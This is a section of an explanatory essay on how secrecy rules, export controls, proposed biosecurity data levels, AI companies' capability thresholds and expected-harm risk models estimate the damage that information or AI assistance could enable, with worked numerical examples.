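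## How secrecy rules and risk models assign the weights

The theorems about bits limit how far an answer can multiply potential harm, but somebody still has to estimate that harm. Governments have made similar judgements for decades, without relying on bit counts, when deciding which documents to classify and which technologies to keep from foreign buyers. AI companies now do the same when deciding which of their models' abilities need special safeguards.

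### Grading secrets by expected damage

US officials classify most secrets under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), though nuclear weapons information comes under a separate law. They mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage and not on the amount of information, so a single word can be classified higher than a warehouse full of paper.

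The three levels are rough weights for harm, and the world model is whatever the official knows about adversaries, defences and likely consequences. The order doesn't require an estimate of probability or casualties, so nobody can tell from the marking whether the official had in mind a certain but moderate loss or an unlikely disaster.

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. If the significant doubt is about the level of classification, the official must choose the lower one. Resolving doubt in favor of less secrecy protects the public's access to information but will let some harmful facts get out.

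The order also allows for weights going out of date. When officials classify information, they set a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long they expect it to remain sensitive. The plan for a troop movement, for example, might stop being sensitive once the troops arrive. If officials can't name an earlier date, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. The order makes exceptions for the identities of human intelligence sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

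A document's classification marking can still differ greatly from the harm its disclosure would enable. A leak doesn't automatically declassify a document, so a file that anyone can read online may remain Top Secret, even though sharing another copy would add little or no harm. The rule makes some sense, because an official release would confirm that the leaked copy is genuine.

### Harmless documents that add up to a secret

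Suppose one public document lists the route of every truck at an army base, and another lists which truck carries ammunition. The documents are complements, since neither is much use to a thief alone, but together they show where the ammunition will be.

Under the executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal an association or relationship that none of them reveals alone and that meets the standard for classification.

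Under this rule, documents can have a greater weight together than the sum of their separate weights. Each truck list has a weight of zero, but the pair could be Secret. The official still has to notice the connection, and 1,000 unclassified documents contain 499,500 pairs.

The rule applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't stop an outsider from combining two lists that are already public. An AI system that can search thousands of public documents makes such compilation much easier.

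### The step from 399 to 400 megahertz

Export controls deal with combinations by fixing a baseline. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled products. It also controls the technology "required" to make many of them, defined as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance.

BIS illustrates this with a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. Technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400. D and E are therefore "required", but A, B and C are not.

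The test resembles a measure of uplift and does not depend on the amount of information. It would still pick out D and E if they fitted on a postcard and A, B and C filled a library.

But a fixed baseline suits only some recipients. A manufacturer who already has A, B, D and E needs only C to reach 400 megahertz. C is as useful to them as D and E are to a manufacturer who has A, B and C, yet the test doesn't count C as "required". The rule makes sense if C is so widely available that controlling it would achieve nothing, which is an empirical claim.

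Officials judge the danger when they put a military aircraft on the list, and the test doesn't measure how much harm each technology could do. BIS notes that technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts as required "regardless of significance". The control also doesn't depend on what a particular buyer makes. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, required technology remains controlled even when someone applies it to a product controlled at a lower level.

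The list of products and the performance thresholds therefore contain the world model. Once officials have set these, an engineer can work out whether a technology is required without knowing anything about wars or smugglers. That makes the test much easier to check than a forecast of damage, but it goes out of date if nobody revises the thresholds. Laptop processors now run at several thousand megahertz, so a 400-megahertz limit set for processors in the 1990s would cover nearly all of them.

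### Grading data by what an AI system could learn

One proposal applies similar grading to the data used to train AI models for biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for it, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes five "biosecurity data levels". The level depends on how much the data could be expected to contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model trained on it, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

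| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below (the vast majority of biological data) | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Host range, survival in the environment and similar properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
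| 3 | Transmissibility, severity and resistance to immunity or treatment in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The scientist leading a project would propose a level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would set the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The system would cover only newly created data, but would apply to privately funded researchers as well as those with government grants.

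The amount of data is secondary to its type. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the Board's rules could depend on quantity as well as on the virus family and the properties being studied. They also propose limits on how much a user can download in a given time. These in effect limit bits, but they apply only after the type of data has determined the level.

Some evidence links a model's training data to its abilities. Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data. When researchers trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses that weren't in the training data.

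The higher levels rest on the less certain assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict how well viruses thrive from sequences alone. If future models can learn dangerous properties from large amounts of level 1 data, the framework would need revision.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", because people apply such a vague standard inconsistently. Yet they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI model. They leave it to the Board to replace this phrase with specific lists of viruses, data types and quantities. Such lists would be easier to apply but would need more frequent updates.

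Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing the data quickly could save many lives. The data would be as informative as before, but the balance of harm and benefit would have changed. This exemption may come too late if officials are slow to recognise an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this kind of worry about the early days of the pandemic.

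*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, takes more account of the recipient. It bases access on both how risky a tool is and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Someone has to verify the users, but legitimate users and would-be attackers no longer have to be given the same access.

### What the AI companies' thresholds measure

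The leading AI companies set thresholds for whole models instead of individual facts. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set one for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one for models whose help to attackers with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

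Anthropic and OpenAI defined these thresholds by what people would become able to do. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the outcome and is close to the definition of enabled harm. None of the three depends on how much information the model discloses.

A company needs only part of a world model to set an ability threshold. It has to decide who counts as a novice, what a novice could do without the AI system, and which tasks matter. It doesn't have to predict how many novices will attempt an attack or how many people would die. That makes the threshold easier to test, but crossing it could mean very different amounts of harm in different years.

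Because OpenAI's threshold uses a 2021 baseline, a model can also cross it while enabling almost no extra harm. Suppose a new model helps a novice only as much as a rival's free model already does. It may add almost no danger, but it still crosses the threshold because neither model existed in 2021. However, if each company compared its model with the best one already available instead of with a 2021 baseline, a series of small improvements could add up to a large increase in danger without any company crossing its threshold.

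The US government is setting a threshold based on ability too. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the results determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the decision, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

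### Multiplying actors, attempts, success and damage

Quantitative risk models include the parts that ability thresholds leave out. In their simplest form, they calculate

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose five groups each make two attempts at a biological attack in a year. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

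5 × 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100

If an AI system raises each attempt's chance of success to 0.2%, the expected number of deaths rises to 200 a year, of which the system enables 100. In most years nobody would die, because even with the AI system there is only about a 2% chance that any of the ten attempts succeeds.

The rest of the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Deaths enabled |
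|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| One attempt a year instead of ten | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 million deaths per success instead of 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| AI raises the chance of success only to 0.11% | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 100 | 400 | 300 |

In the first three rows, the AI system doubles the chance of success, which is the most an answer with a min-capacity of 1 bit could do. An inspector who counted the possible answers could confirm that limit but could not tell whether the doubling would enable 10 deaths or 10,000. In the last row, expected deaths quadruple because the system also persuades more people to try.

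Multiplication also compounds errors. Suppose each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The estimate of 100 enabled deaths could then be anywhere from about 11 to 900.

A less obvious mistake is to multiply averages when the inputs are related. Suppose novices make nine of the ten attempts. They have no chance of success, but each attempt would kill 1,000 people if it worked. A skilled group makes the tenth attempt, which has a 1% chance of killing 91,000. The average chance of success is 0.1% and the average damage is 10,000 deaths, so the formula gives 100 expected deaths, as before. Only the skilled group can succeed, so the correct figure is 1% of 91,000, or 910. A model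 should therefore calculate expected deaths separately for each kind of attacker.

In 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI built nine models for different kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, how an AI system's scores on tests of hacking skill would affect each of these quantities. A computer simulation then combined the answers, including their uncertainties. The test scores are measured, but the estimate of damage from a given score depends on the experts' world models.

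### How little history says about the inputs

For biological attacks, the inputs are especially hard to estimate because such attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the deadliest in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If deadlier attacks happened at a constant rate, 25 years without one would rule out only rates above about 12% a year, at 95% confidence. The record is therefore compatible with one such attack a decade or one in a thousand years.

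The number of capable people is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and almost none of the recipients become terrorists. Steph Batalis, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Transformer, argues that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about malicious people of average ability, who may be numerous and could get the skills they lack from AI.

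Two risk models can assume that an AI system tells its users the same things and still differ in their estimates of harm because they assume different numbers of potential attackers. Helping novices could be catastrophic if 1,000 people would attempt an attack once it became easy, but it matters much less if only two would.

The damage from a successful attack is uncertain too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Transformer reports that the cult had planned a more effective method of release, which could have killed hundreds or thousands. The cult had already made the sarin, so the number of deaths depended on how it was released, a step that most tests of AI systems don't examine.

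Experiments can narrow the range of some inputs. If AI multiplied the chance of success in the example by a factor within the laboratory trial's pooled interval, 0.74 to 2.62, expected deaths with AI would be between 74 and 262. No comparable experiment could measure how many people would attempt an attack.

### Who can check the weights

Most classification decisions are copies of earlier ones. An authorized official makes the original decision about the damage disclosure could cause, and others apply the same marking whenever they reuse the information. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, the last government-wide count, from 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions and 49 million copied ones, or more than 800 copies for each original.

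The executive order requires agencies to review their guidance periodically, using an up-to-date assessment of likely damage, but old judgements can still last a long time. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) complains that interviews collected by the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 are still classified, against the commission's wishes.

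Officials also disagree about damage. The Knight Institute reports that the CIA sometimes insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release. The institute wants Congress to require a strict definition of "damage to the national security", which might make decisions more consistent, though two agencies could share a definition and still expect different consequences from releasing the same document.

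Auditors can check paperwork much more easily than forecasts of damage. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from ISOO, the office that oversees classification, describes a review of nine of the guides that tell staff how to mark information. Eight had deficiencies, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. The office also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it reviewed, most often a missing list of sources. Its inspectors look for documents marked too high or too low, but they can't observe the damage that would have followed if a secret document had been public.

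The Pentagon hopes AI will make classification more reliable. In an October 2026 memo, Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and ordered a trial of AI-aided tools (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). Such tools could apply the rules more consistently, but if they learned from past decisions, they could also reproduce the mistakes in them.

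Risk models have the same difficulty with forecasts, but they make disagreements easier to locate. Suppose one expert in the biological example estimates that the AI system enables 100 deaths a year and another estimates 10. If they had only called the danger "serious" and "moderate", nobody would know why they differed. By comparing their inputs to the formula, they may find that they disagree only about whether to expect ten attempts a year or one. They can then look for evidence about attempts, such as police records of failed plots, instead of arguing about what the AI system disclosed.
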